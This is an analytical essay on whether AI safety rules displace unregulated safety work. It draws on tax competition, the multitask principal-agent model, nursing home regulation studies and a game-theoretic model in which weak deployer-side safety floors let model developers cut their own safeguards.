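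This is good evidence that governments look for whichever instrument is still unrestricted. We can't calculate the size of the offset from it, because the study records which countries changed their credits but not how much they paid out or what they would have paid without the agreement. Some governments also had other reasons to subsidise industry or clean energy. Special low rates on income from patents barely changed between 2020 and 2024 in the 32 tax systems with comparable data, even though the minimum tax makes them less useful.

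Koch and colleagues also mention that American direct investment in Singapore grew by 77% between 2020 and 2024, but they do not attribute this to the minimum tax alone. Singapore's top-up tax only began in 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of any shift.

The gain from the minimum tax is uncertain too. Vella cites an OECD estimate that the tax will halve the profits that companies shift to low-tax countries. If that is roughly right, the agreement might be worth having even with generous credits, since the credits mostly reward companies for real staff and buildings. He also suggests that governments that can no longer compete on corporate tax could compete harder through other taxes or regulation. This would be the closest parallel to an AI developer cutting cyber testing after building an image filter, but he offers it only as a possibility.

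By 2026, 155 of the 218 tax systems with data, including those of the United States, China and India, had introduced none of the agreement's mechanisms. After the United States threatened retaliatory taxes in 2025, negotiators agreed in January 2026 that American multinationals would be largely exempt from other countries' top-up taxes, except those that low-tax countries collect on profits earned within their own borders.

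The same package also let governments offer more subsidies. Dom (2026), in *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives*, explains that ordinary credits tied to real spending or production no longer trigger a top-up tax, up to a cap. The cap is 5.5% of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of physical assets, whichever is larger, or 1% of the value of those assets. A company with a payroll of €200 million could therefore receive at least €11 million in such credits without triggering the tax. Dom found no published impact assessment for the change. His own estimates suggest that, relative to the size of their economies, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium could offer much more of this support than Estonia, Croatia or Latvia, though they don't predict how much each government will offer.

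PwC notes that each country must put the change into its own law first, so it will not take effect everywhere at once. In Bloomberg Tax's *Incentives Flexibility to Help Countries Adopt Global Tax Deal* (2026), a senior OECD official argued that the freedom to offer "more generous" incentives would help more countries join. The governments jointly loosened the agreement itself, partly to keep it together, whereas in the models of partial coordination the agreement is fixed first and each government then weakens the instruments that the agreement doesn't cover. A stricter agreement can lose members, which is a reason for lawmakers who see a large spillover to be cautious about closing every gap in a rule.

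The agreement has also put some pressure on countries to raise their taxes. Koch and colleagues looked at each country's ten largest sources of foreign investment and at how many of them tax their own companies' low-taxed foreign profits. A country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have its own top-up tax when that share was 10 points higher. A low-tax country has little reason not to collect the tax itself if its investors would otherwise pay it at home.

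### Limits on special tax breaks

Keen predicted that governments barred from offering special tax rates would compete through their general rate instead. Ireland's single 12.5% corporate tax rate fits this prediction well, but the broader evidence is harder to interpret.

In 2015, the OECD set a standard under which a country may offer a special low rate on patent income only to the extent that a company carries out the underlying work there. Many countries redesigned their regimes to comply. General corporate tax rates fell over the next six years, from an average of 31.5% to 27.0% in the G7 group of large economies and by smaller amounts elsewhere, but they had been falling since the early 1980s, when the OECD average was above 47%. The 2018 cut in the US federal rate from 35% to 21% accounts for about two-fifths of the G7's decline. Rates also stopped falling after 2021, although the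 limits on patent regimes stayed in place. This evidence doesn't refute Keen's prediction, but it gives it little support beyond the Irish case.

A headline rate can also be a poor guide to what companies pay. Malta has kept a rate of 35% throughout, but it refunds up to six-sevenths of the tax to shareholders, which can bring the real rate down to 5%. An abstract on European Sources Online reports that over two earlier decades, EU and G7 governments cut their rates but also taxed a broader share of profits, so the effective tax on a company's least profitable investments stayed fairly stable. Looking only at the rates would have exaggerated the damage done by competition.

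### Whether governments follow their rivals

A fall in taxes everywhere doesn't prove that governments are competing. They might all have read the same economists. To separate the two, researchers estimate a *reaction function*, which relates one government's choice to the choices of its rivals:

tᵢ = aᵢ + βt̄ + other influences

Here tᵢ is country i's tax rate, t̄ is the weighted average rate of the other countries, and aᵢ accounts for permanent differences specific to country i. If β is positive, governments cut their tax rates when other countries cut theirs, and if it is zero, they don't respond to other countries' rates.

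Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, estimated how countries' corporate tax rates responded to one another, using data from 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999. When the other countries' average rate fell by 1 percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. If every country first cuts its rate by 1 point for domestic reasons, and each then responds to the others, each country's total cut is 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points.

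The paper's most persuasive result is that countries reacted to one another's tax rates only where they had no capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money abroad. This points to competition for something mobile, because governments that were merely copying a fashionable idea would probably have copied it with or without controls. The paper attributes almost all of the fall in tax rates over the period to the removal of capital controls.

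The same reaction that drives a race to the bottom can also raise standards. With β at 0.7, a floor that forces some countries to raise their standards by 1 point gives the rest a reason to raise theirs.

Studies of regulation find weaker or more mixed effects. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how strictly US states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. Federal law sets much of the standard in these programmes, but the states do most of the inspecting and punishing, so they have limited room to compete on the standards and more room to compete on enforcement. States adjusted their enforcement towards that of the states they compete with for investment, whether those states were stricter or more lenient. This doesn't fit a race to the bottom, in which states would respond only to more lenient competitors.

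In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) used data on 135 countries over 18 years and found that countries tended to weaken their protection of workers when comparable countries weakened theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the labour laws themselves, and it was strongest among countries whose standards were already low. So a country could keep its law on unions but enforce it less. These are correlations, adjusted for other influences, and shared shocks such as a regional debt crisis could still explain part of the pattern.

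Something similar has happened with taxes. Vella notes that governments have deliberately weakened their rules against tax avoidance, or never adopted them, to attract business. According to Koch and colleagues, evidence from companies suggests that what they owe under the standardised minimum tax rules still depends on how strictly each country enforces its tax law. Letting enforcement slip is politically easier than repealing a popular law, and harder for outsiders to see. Similarly, a published safety framework could stay the same while the testing behind it became less thorough.

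### When strict rules spread

Sometimes the strictest jurisdiction sets the standard for everyone. *Trading Up* (Vogel, 1995) called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car exhaust. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep California's buyers, and then had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere.

The effect requires a large, rich market with strict rules, and producers who cannot afford to leave it. It also helps if strict rules give some producers an advantage, since those producers will then lobby for the rules. The effect is strongest for rules about the product itself. A state can refuse to admit a car that pollutes too much, but it has much less control over pollution from a distant factory that makes low-emission cars.

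Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how companies follow European Union rules worldwide though no treaty requires it. She set out five conditions for this. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as European consumers. The company must also find it too costly or impractical to run a separate version for each market.

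The fourth condition explains why taxes and product rules can have different effects. Capital can leave a country with a high tax, but a company that sells to European customers is subject to European law wherever it is based. An AI rule that applies to every model sold in a market is therefore harder to avoid by relocating than one that applies only to developers based there.

The fifth condition holds for some AI safety terms but not others. A developer usually tests one underlying model and sells it in many countries, so six weeks of testing done for Europe also covers the model sold in Brazil. An image filter is easier to switch on in one country and off in another. Testing required by one country's law would therefore probably spread to more countries than a required filter would.

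Neither Vogel nor Bradford, however, shows that strict rules protect the practices they leave out. A developer that applies a European filter worldwide might still shorten its cyber tests to free up resources for it. Because users everywhere rely on the same underlying model, the shorter tests would affect all of them. The Brussels effect would then spread the negative spillover as well as the benefit of the filter.

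### Competition over AI rules

Governments have reason to compete over AI regulation, since many want to attract AI companies and fear falling behind a rival state. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to promote their national interests. Companies also act strategically, and sometimes try to shape regulation to serve themselves.

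The paper describes a trade-off between two risks. If countries have different rules, companies can practise *regulatory arbitrage* by moving an activity to wherever the law suits them best. A government can resist this by insisting on its own rules for its own market, but if many do so, the world market fragments and companies face a different law in every country. Common standards would reduce both problems. The paper predicts that they will emerge mainly among clubs of countries with similar interests, and that the high stakes will push other governments towards isolation. Examples from the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing make this account plausible, but they don't show whether governments have weakened AI rules in response to one another.

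In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) recounts that the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The moratorium did not become law. Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country should give up safety rules because the security gained from every month of extra speed outweighs the risk those rules would remove.

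Abiri thinks the case for weaker AI rules fails even if national security is all that matters. The first supposed gain is a lasting technological lead, but he replies that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting safety for a short advantage. The second is faster innovation, but he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and he cites research on environmental regulation that generally found small effects on competitiveness. The third is greater security, but he argues that weaker rules would first help hostile states spread disinformation, then put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually lead countries to deploy systems they can't control.

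The first argument is less decisive than it looks, because its figures come from a report published in early 2025 and a government could read a shrinking gap as a reason to hurry. Even a short lead could be valuable to a government that expects one decisive breakthrough. Abiri's second argument matters more for spillovers. If careful rules place little burden on developers, governments have little to gain by undercutting one another and so little reason to race. Environmental law offers relevant evidence, but the comparison is imperfect because a filter on a factory chimney doesn't usually delay the factory's next product, whereas two more weeks of testing can delay a model.

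Even if Abiri is right about the gains, governments may still race. They act on what they believe about their rivals, and he argues that the belief survives because it suits technology companies and gives politicians a simple story. His article also concerns the removal of safety rules in general, so it doesn't show that a government that adopts one AI rule then weakens another.

### What carries over to AI developers

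Governments adapted quickly to the minimum tax's definitions. Bermuda and Singapore studied what counted as a qualifying credit and designed one to meet the definition. A developer's lawyers can do the same when a law requires an "evaluation" without fixing its length, as the European rules for general-purpose models do.

Developers can also change course faster than governments. Bermuda needed a new act, which anyone could read, to introduce its credits, whereas a company can decide in one meeting to shorten an internal test, and outsiders may never find out. Because such changes can go unseen, researchers will struggle to repeat the tax studies with AI developers. Devereux and colleagues had data on 21 countries over 18 years, or 378 country-years if the data were complete. There are far fewer frontier developers, and most of their published safety frameworks have only a short record.

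Shifting to a substitute costs governments money but saves developers money. A country that replaces a low tax rate with refundable credits has to fund them, which some poorer countries can't afford to do. A developer that replaces cyber testing with a legally required filter saves the cost of the testing. Tight budgets therefore discourage this shift among governments but could encourage it among developers, unless customers, insurers or the risk of a lawsuit make skipping the tests expensive.

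AI law also has no equivalent of a top-up tax. When a low-tax country collects too little, another government can collect the rest, so the country gains very little by undercutting others. But if a developer tests a model for four weeks instead of six, no other government can add the missing two weeks. A government with a large market could partly fill this gap by requiring proof of six weeks of testing before anyone may sell the model to its residents. Bradford's conditions would then determine whether developers ran the longer test for everyone or kept their best models out of that market.

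## How required safety work displaces or supports other safety work

A developer with no rivals might still cut its cyber testing after building a required image filter, because the same people may have to do both jobs. Economists have studied this problem mainly in employment, where an employer can measure some of a worker's duties but not others. In an AI company, the effect would depend on how much new money the company provides and how much the required work also helps with other safety work. The best comparison comes from American nursing homes. Some rules about one part of care led homes to cut back on other parts, but at least one such rule still reduced serious failings overall.

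### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect whatever the test doesn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The model identifies the conditions under which this neglect occurs.

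A worker divides her effort between task 1, which her employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer can't. She puts effort t₁ into task 1 and t₂ into task 2, at a personal cost C that depends on both. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of task 1. She adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her as much as it earns:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

C₁ is the worker's cost of doing a little more of task 1, and C₂ is her cost of doing a little more of task 2. She does some of task 2 without extra pay because the model assumes that people are happy to work up to a point.

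When the employer raises α, she does more of task 1. Her effort on task 2 then has to change until C₂ is zero again, which gives

change in t₂ per unit of t₁ = −C₁₂ / C₂₂

C₂₂, which is positive, is how fast the cost of further work on task 2 rises as she does more of it. C₁₂ is how much work on task 1 adds to that cost. If both tasks draw on the same energy, C₁₂ is positive, and doing more of task 1 leads her to do less of task 2. If task 1 makes task 2 easier, C₁₂ is negative, and she does more of both.

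An employer who understands this will choose a smaller bonus when the tasks compete:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on tasks 1 and 2. The numerator is the value of extra work on task 1 minus the value of the work on task 2 that it displaces. The denominator accounts for risk, where r is how much the worker dislikes an uncertain income, σ² is the error in measuring task 1, and C₁₁ is the task 1 equivalent of C₂₂.

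Suppose measurement is exact, so that the denominator equals 1, and that B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 15. If each unit of task 1 displaces 0.4 units of task 2, the best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces 0.8 units, the formula gives 10 − 12 = −2, so the employer shouldn't reward task 1 at all, even though the task is useful and easy to measure.

The strongest result is that if a worker cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it, any bonus for task 1, however small, makes her abandon task 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't easily measure the builder's attention to detail, and a job done without it is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed amount with no bonus for speed, because the builder is then willing to divide his time however the owner asks.

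Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees of the same chains kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down. The contrast fits the theory, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

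### How a law differs from a bonus

AI laws usually set a requirement and threaten a fine for missing it, rather than paying for each unit of safety work. Once a required image filter satisfies the regulator, the developer gains little legal benefit from improving it further. A clear requirement can therefore divert only as many hours from other safety work as compliance takes, whereas a bonus for each improvement could divert all of them. A vague requirement could divert more than a clear one, because if nobody knows what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard, a cautious legal department may keep asking for more work on the filter.

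Companies also do safety work that no law requires, much as the worker in the model does some of task 2 without a bonus. If each week of testing that managers cut makes them worry more about a cyberattack, C₂₂ is high and displacement stays small.

The same problem can arise inside the company. If promotions on the safety team depend on passing an audit of the image filter, engineers will prefer working on the filter to looking for cyber risks nobody has thought of yet, because a manager can't easily tell a diligent search that finds nothing from a lazy one.

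Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer could likewise give the image filter to a compliance team and open-ended cyber testing to a separate group with its own budget. This would protect the testing only if managers didn't move people between the two groups whenever a legal deadline approached.

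How much the two jobs compete also depends on the resource that is scarce:

- **Staff.** An engineer who builds image filters may not know how to judge whether a model would help a hacker. If the skills are different enough, the filter takes no hours directly from cyber testing, although the two may still compete for the same salary budget.
- **Time before release.** Two teams can work during the same six weeks. But if the filter requires changes to the model itself, the cyber testers may have to wait for the final version, and a fixed release date would then leave them less time.
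- **Compute.** Running a new model through thousands of image tests uses machines that could otherwise run cyber tests. The company can rent more, but perhaps not within the month.

A developer could have plenty of money and still have too few experts or too little time. Each resource therefore needs its own calculation.

### A budget and overlap calculation

A simple accounting rule combines new resources with overlap between tasks. It is an illustration and not an established formula:

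change in b = −(1 − e − s) × added required work

Here b is the hours of useful work done on the unregulated task each week. The share of the added work that a new budget pays for is now e, and the share of the added work that also serves the unregulated task is s.

Suppose the image filter adds 15 hours of work a week and new hiring covers half of them, so e is 0.5. The other 7.5 hours come out of cyber testing. If 40% of the work on the filter also helps with cyber testing, s is 0.4 and cyber testing gets back the equivalent of 6 hours, for a net loss of 1.5. If s is 0.7, it gets back the equivalent of 10.5 hours, for a net gain of 3.

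| Share paid for by new budget (e) | Share that also serves cyber testing (s) | Hours taken from cyber testing | Hours of filter work that help it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 10.5 | +3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cyber testing loses hours whenever e and s add up to less than 1. If an hour of either kind of work prevents the same amount of harm, losing 1.5 hours of cyber testing offsets 10% of the benefit from 15 hours of filter work. The law would increase harm overall only if an hour of cyber testing prevented more than ten times as much harm as an hour of filter work.

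The rule is pessimistic because it counts every unfunded hour as taken from cyber testing. If the company took half of the 7.5 hours from product development instead, cyber testing would gain 2.25 hours when s is 0.4. Managers who reserve a fixed share of staff time for "safety" might not allow this, but managers who judge each task separately might.

Only the work that a requirement adds can displace other safety work. If the developer was already spending 12 hours a week on image safety when the ban arrived, the ban adds 3 hours rather than 15, and the loss in the third row of the table falls from 1.5 hours to 0.3. Laws such as California's SB 53 partly make existing practice mandatory, so a developer that already published a safety framework and followed it has less new work to do and less reason to take staff from elsewhere.

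The overlap can also change over time. Building a test system to comply with a rule might take most of a team's hours in the first year and very few afterwards, while testers doing unregulated work keep using it. A study that measured only the months around the compliance deadline would find displacement, even if the rule later helped the unregulated work.

### Which AI safety work overlaps

Evaluation tools are probably the clearest example of overlap between required and other safety work. To check an image filter, a developer needs software that sends a model thousands of requests, records the answers and flags the suspicious ones. The developer could reuse much of this software for cyber tests by changing the requests.

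Incident logging also supports other safety work. The American state laws require developers to report serious incidents within days, so companies need records detailed enough to show what a model did and who was using it. Investigators can use the same records to trace fraud or an attempted cyberattack. Protecting a model's weights supports other safeguards too, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its filters.

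Other required work has little use outside its own subject. A collection of labelled pictures can help train a filter to recognise intimate images, but not malicious code. Lawyers and data staff do most of the work on the copyright policy and the summary of training data that the EU requires. If cyber testers have to spend time on these documents, it does little to help their testing.

These are judgments about the nature of the work, not measurements of s. It would also be easy to overestimate s by assuming that shared software means shared safety benefits. For example, an automated system designed for pictures might produce a long report on cyber risk without testing whether the model can break into a real network. The hours spent on that report would appear to support cyber testing but would add little to it.

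### Report cards in nursing homes

Nursing homes are useful for studying displacement because there are thousands of them and inspectors check many aspects of care, including some that a given rule does not cover. In April 2002, the US agency that runs Medicare began publishing a small set of quality measures for every home in six pilot states. It extended these report cards nationwide in November.

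*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu 2012) found that nursing homes' scores improved on published quality measures and got worse on unpublished ones. It found no evidence that the homes cut spending on staff or other things that affect quality. They seem to have shifted effort toward the published measures without reducing the total, as the multitask model predicts.

A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, gives more detail about how this happened. It uses inspections of 5,434 homes in pilot and non-pilot states between January and September 2002, some before the pilot began and some after. Lu compared the change in pilot states with the change elsewhere, adjusting for differences between homes, states and seasons. The two groups had followed similar trends before April.

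In the pilot states, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with an average of 4.6%. The share confined to bed also fell. Three other published measures, including the share of residents who needed help with daily activities, did not clearly change. Lu points out that even excellent nursing can't restore some abilities, so homes won't necessarily find it worthwhile to try to improve a measure just because it is published.

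Over the same period, inspectors recorded 1.2 more deficiencies per inspection than they otherwise would have. Almost all of the increase was in residents' quality of life and in administration, which the report cards didn't cover. Deficiencies in the unpublished aspects of nursing care did not increase. Lu suggests that the published measures competed for nurses' time, but that better work on those measures also improved related care, and the two effects cancelled out. In terms of the accounting rule, s was high for tasks close to the published measures and low for the rest.

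The 1,035 nonprofit homes in the sample responded in much the same way as the 4,244 for-profit ones, although a charity might be expected to be less tempted to neglect what outsiders can't easily see. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on unpublished aspects. As a group, nonprofits had fewer deficiencies to begin with, so their mission may still have mattered, but it didn't prevent the shift.

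This is fairly strong evidence of displacement, but it has limits. It covers at most six months after the report cards began, and other events in the six pilot states that spring could have affected the results. Deficiencies also partly reflect how inspectors do their job. Lu warns against concluding that overall quality fell, because the published measures may be the ones that matter most for residents' health.

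### Minimum staffing rules

A staffing law is closer to a floor in AI regulation than a report card is, because it requires a specific input rather than only making good care more profitable. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) examines laws in California and Ohio that set a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. According to the trade publication McKnight's, the study used more than 45,000 yearly records of individual homes from 1996 to 2006, including homes in other states for comparison.

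Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average. However, the laws counted an hour from a nursing aide the same as one from a professional nurse, and nursing homes shifted towards aides. The laws also didn't cover staff who don't provide care directly, and homes employed fewer of them.

In *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, Bowblis and Hyer used inspection data from 1999 to 2004 to track how staffing within each nursing home changed as state requirements changed. Higher nurse staffing requirements were associated with fewer workers in housekeeping, food service and activities. An administrator who needs more nursing hours from the same budget can spend less on cleaning and recreation without breaking the staffing law.

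Residents of the homes that Chen and Grabowski studied nevertheless seem to have benefited. Severe deficiencies fell, and some health conditions that need intensive nursing improved. The spillover on support staff was negative, but on these measures it came nowhere near outweighing the benefits. Dirty rooms and boredom also harm residents, though, and a measure of severe deficiencies might miss them.

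The shift towards aides shows a different risk, because it weakened part of what the law was meant to improve. This happened because the law counted hours without distinguishing between skills. An AI rule that counted safety tests but ignored their difficulty might similarly lead a developer to replace a few days of attacks by experts with many easy automated questions.

### Why the results differ

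*Does Information Matter?* (2011) reached a different conclusion from Lu's about the 2002 report cards. It found that they were generally unrelated to homes' quality or consumer demand, though homes that faced more competition improved more than those that faced less.

Averaging could explain part of this disagreement, because a combined measure may hardly change if published measures improve while unpublished ones get worse. But the two sets of results also differ on whether report cards changed consumers' choices, since Lu found that demand became sensitive to the published scores.

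The finding about competition fits the multitask model. A home with a waiting list and no rival nearby earns little by improving its score, so α is close to zero. It has little reason to work harder on the published measures or to take time from anything else. By the same reasoning, a weakly enforced AI rule would probably displace little other safety work, but it also wouldn't achieve much of its purpose.

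Money also matters. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a 2026 study by its executive director, Rachel Werner, and three co-authors. The study examined staffing mandates using data from nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states over 14 years. Half of the states had no mandate during that period. Mandates raised staffing and did not lead to closures. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but net patient revenue rose by about $546,000.

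If homes spent enough of this revenue on care, e could have reached 1 and they would not have needed to cut other services. The figures don't show that they did, since homes could also have kept the money as profit. Werner was unsure why revenue rose. Homes may have admitted more patients with profitable Medicare coverage, or states may have raised payments for residents on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. If states paid more, the public covered part of the mandate's cost. AI safety laws don't usually come with higher government payments, so a developer would have to find the money itself or raise its prices.

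The result can also depend on when it is measured. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely for some time, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* likewise found strong responses to inspection in several main areas of care, but nearly all of these responses disappeared as soon as the inspection ended.

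A home that prepares for inspections shifts effort toward the days when it expects to be checked, much as it might shift effort toward the tasks that are checked. Inspection records may therefore make care on other days look better than it is. Lu's comparison between states should remove this error if homes everywhere prepared for inspections in the same way, but not if the report cards changed how they prepared.

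AI developers could behave similarly around the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. A company could assign its best engineers to the records and procedures the auditor will examine, then return them to other work when the auditor leaves. This might take staff from cyber testing in the weeks around the audit and from the audited work during the rest of the year. An annual figure for safety staff would not show either change.

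### What compliance costs AI developers

A common argument for AI safety rules is that they cost almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. The opinion post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, from Strange Loop Canon, relays an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety regulations of the kind under discussion in the United States would add at most 1–2% to training costs. The post explains this by comparing about $25 million for testing with $25 billion for training runs.

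These figures don't match, because $25 million is 0.1% of $25 billion, while 1–2% would be $250–500 million. The estimate may include other costs, but as the post presents it, it gives only a rough idea of the scale. It is also second-hand, not taken from any company's accounts.

Even an exact figure for compliance costs as a share of training costs would be little help in measuring displacement, which depends on how the developer funds the required work. Suppose a developer spends $25 billion on a training programme and $100 million a year on safety work, and a new law requires $25 million of testing. The testing costs 0.1% as much as the training programme, whether or not it displaces other safety work. That other work can continue as before if the company adds $25 million to its safety budget, but it loses a quarter of its funding if the budget stays at $100 million.

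A budget increase is easier to grant when the requirement is cheap. A developer that can afford $25 billion for training can afford another $25 million for testing, which should keep e high. Many nursing homes have much less room in their budgets, so a rich AI company may cut its other safety work less than they cut cleaning and activities.

Strange Loop Canon objects that outside evaluators and legal reviews not only cost money but also slow down everyone who has to work with them. The post compares this to Facebook's legal department, which has about 2.5% of the company's 80,000 employees. It argues that the department burdens the business far more than its size suggests, though it also prevents some harm. The comparison is suggestive, but the post doesn't measure the burden.

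If required safety work slows other work, the effect on safety depends on which work slows down. When legal reviews delay new features, the main loss is commercial. When they take up the time of the few researchers who understand a dangerous capability, other safety tests may suffer even if the company has plenty of money, because new employees can't gain several years of experience before the next release.

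The post also notes that large laboratories already spend enormous sums on evaluating their models and monitoring behaviour, and it describes much of AI safety as ordinary engineering needed to make products work. To the extent this is true, a law adds less new work than its list of duties suggests. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep tests that make their products more reliable, but tests for rare disasters have less commercial value and would be easier to cut.

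Figures on the size of safety teams would help only if they distinguished between kinds of work. If a team grows from 20 people to 26 after a law takes effect, and eight of the 26 work on compliance, which nobody did before, then the number of people doing other safety work has fallen from 20 to 18. To estimate e, a researcher would need to know how many of those eight jobs the company created because of the law, and how many people it would have hired anyway. Estimating s is harder, because the researcher would have to judge how much of the eight people's work the other 18 can use.

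## When a rule covers the deployer but not the model developer

A hospital that wants an AI assistant usually buys it from a software company, which adapts a developer's general model to medical work. The developer and the software company can both make the assistant safer, so a law that sets a safety standard only for the software company may lead the developer to do less. In one economic model, this free-riding can leave the assistant less safe than it would have been without the law. This effect does not appear in a later economic model that makes different assumptions about how the companies pay each other. Both models are theoretical, and neither shows that any particular company cut its safeguards after a law placed duties on its customers.

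### How the game works

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer and a "domain specialist", a company that adapts the developer's model for one market. The paper began as a preprint, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in July 2026. The game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, the specialist or both.
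2. The two companies agree on how to share the product's revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to safety level x.
4. The specialist adapts the model and brings the final product to level y, which cannot be lower than x.
5. Customers buy the product, and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can walk away if it expects to lose money, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality and customers pay more for a safer one:

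developer's profit = δry − c₀x²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

Without a rule, the specialist adds (1 − δ)r / 2c₁ to whatever level of safety it receives. Each unit of safety that the developer builds in therefore makes the final product one unit safer. The developer anticipates this and invests until another unit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, which gives x = δr / 2c₀.

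### A floor that lowers safety

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally. Without a rule, the developer invests 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Each company receives revenue of 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the developer can now stop investing in safety altogether, and the specialist will still have to bring the product to 0.4 by itself. If the developer stops, its revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend on safety. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, so it stops investing, and the product's final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

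Without the rule, the developer could also have stopped investing, but the specialist would then have brought the product only to 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125. The floor makes free-riding profitable because it guarantees that the specialist will do more.

The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04. It stays in the market because a small profit is better than none.

To find the range of floors with this effect, write θ for the floor. A developer that stops investing earns 0.5θ, so it stops if

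0.5θ > 0.1875, or θ > 0.375

At a floor of 0.3, for example, stopping would earn it only 0.15, so the floor changes nothing. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety below the original 0.5. The law therefore reduces safety at floors between 0.375 and 0.5, or 75% to 100% of the level the companies would have reached without it.

In this example, the specialist's contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.4 while the developer's falls from 0.25 to zero. The offset is 0.25 / 0.15, or 167%. With a floor of 0.6, the developer still cuts its investment to about 0.05, but the specialist contributes about 0.55. The offset is about 66%, so the law improves safety even though the developer does much less.

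### The backfire theorem

Laufer and his co-authors prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. In any safety-only game with these cost curves, if both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a floor on the specialist alone that makes the final product less safe than no rule would. Write y₀ for final safety without a rule. A floor θ backfires exactly when two conditions hold:

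θ < y₀

developer's profit when the specialist only just complies > developer's profit without the rule

If the specialist can make a profit without any help from the developer, the second condition becomes

θ > y₀ − δr / 4c₀

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

Such a floor always exists because moving the floor closer to y₀ from below can make the developer's loss from free-riding arbitrarily small, but not its saving. When the floor is just below y₀, free-riding makes the product slightly less safe and loses the developer a little revenue, but saves the developer a substantial part of its safety costs.

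The full version of the game adds performance as a second quality that customers pay for. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both qualities without a rule, unless work on one quality raises the cost of the other too much. In their simulations with a floor on the specialist alone, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the specialist.

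In one example with a single developer and three specialists in different markets, a minimum safety standard for the specialists made two of the three products less safe and reduced total safety. Products in different markets start from different levels of safety, so a standard that requires real improvement from one product can be weak for another.

In this model, the only kind of law that can backfire is one that requires deployers to do roughly what they already do. Lawmakers might consider such a law the safest kind, since it costs companies little. A minimum requirement on the developer alone never backfires in the model, even if it requires roughly what developers already do, as California's SB 53 partly does.

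In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### Why sharing revenue differently does not remove the effect

A specialist that loses most of its profit might ask for a larger share of the revenue, which would narrow the range of harmful floors but not eliminate it. With the same costs, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 are harmful if the developer gets 20% of the revenue. If it gets 80%, the harmful range starts at about 0.30. A developer with a larger share would have invested more without the rule, so it has more to save by free-riding.

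The companies might also choose a new share once they know the rule. Laufer and his co-authors work through an example with a floor of 0.49, assuming that the companies choose the share that maximises their combined profit. The developer's share rises from 50% to almost 88%. The developer still invests 0.245, the specialist only breaks even, and the product's safety reaches 0.49, which is just 0.01 lower than without the rule. Simulations with three other standard theories of bargaining gave the same result.

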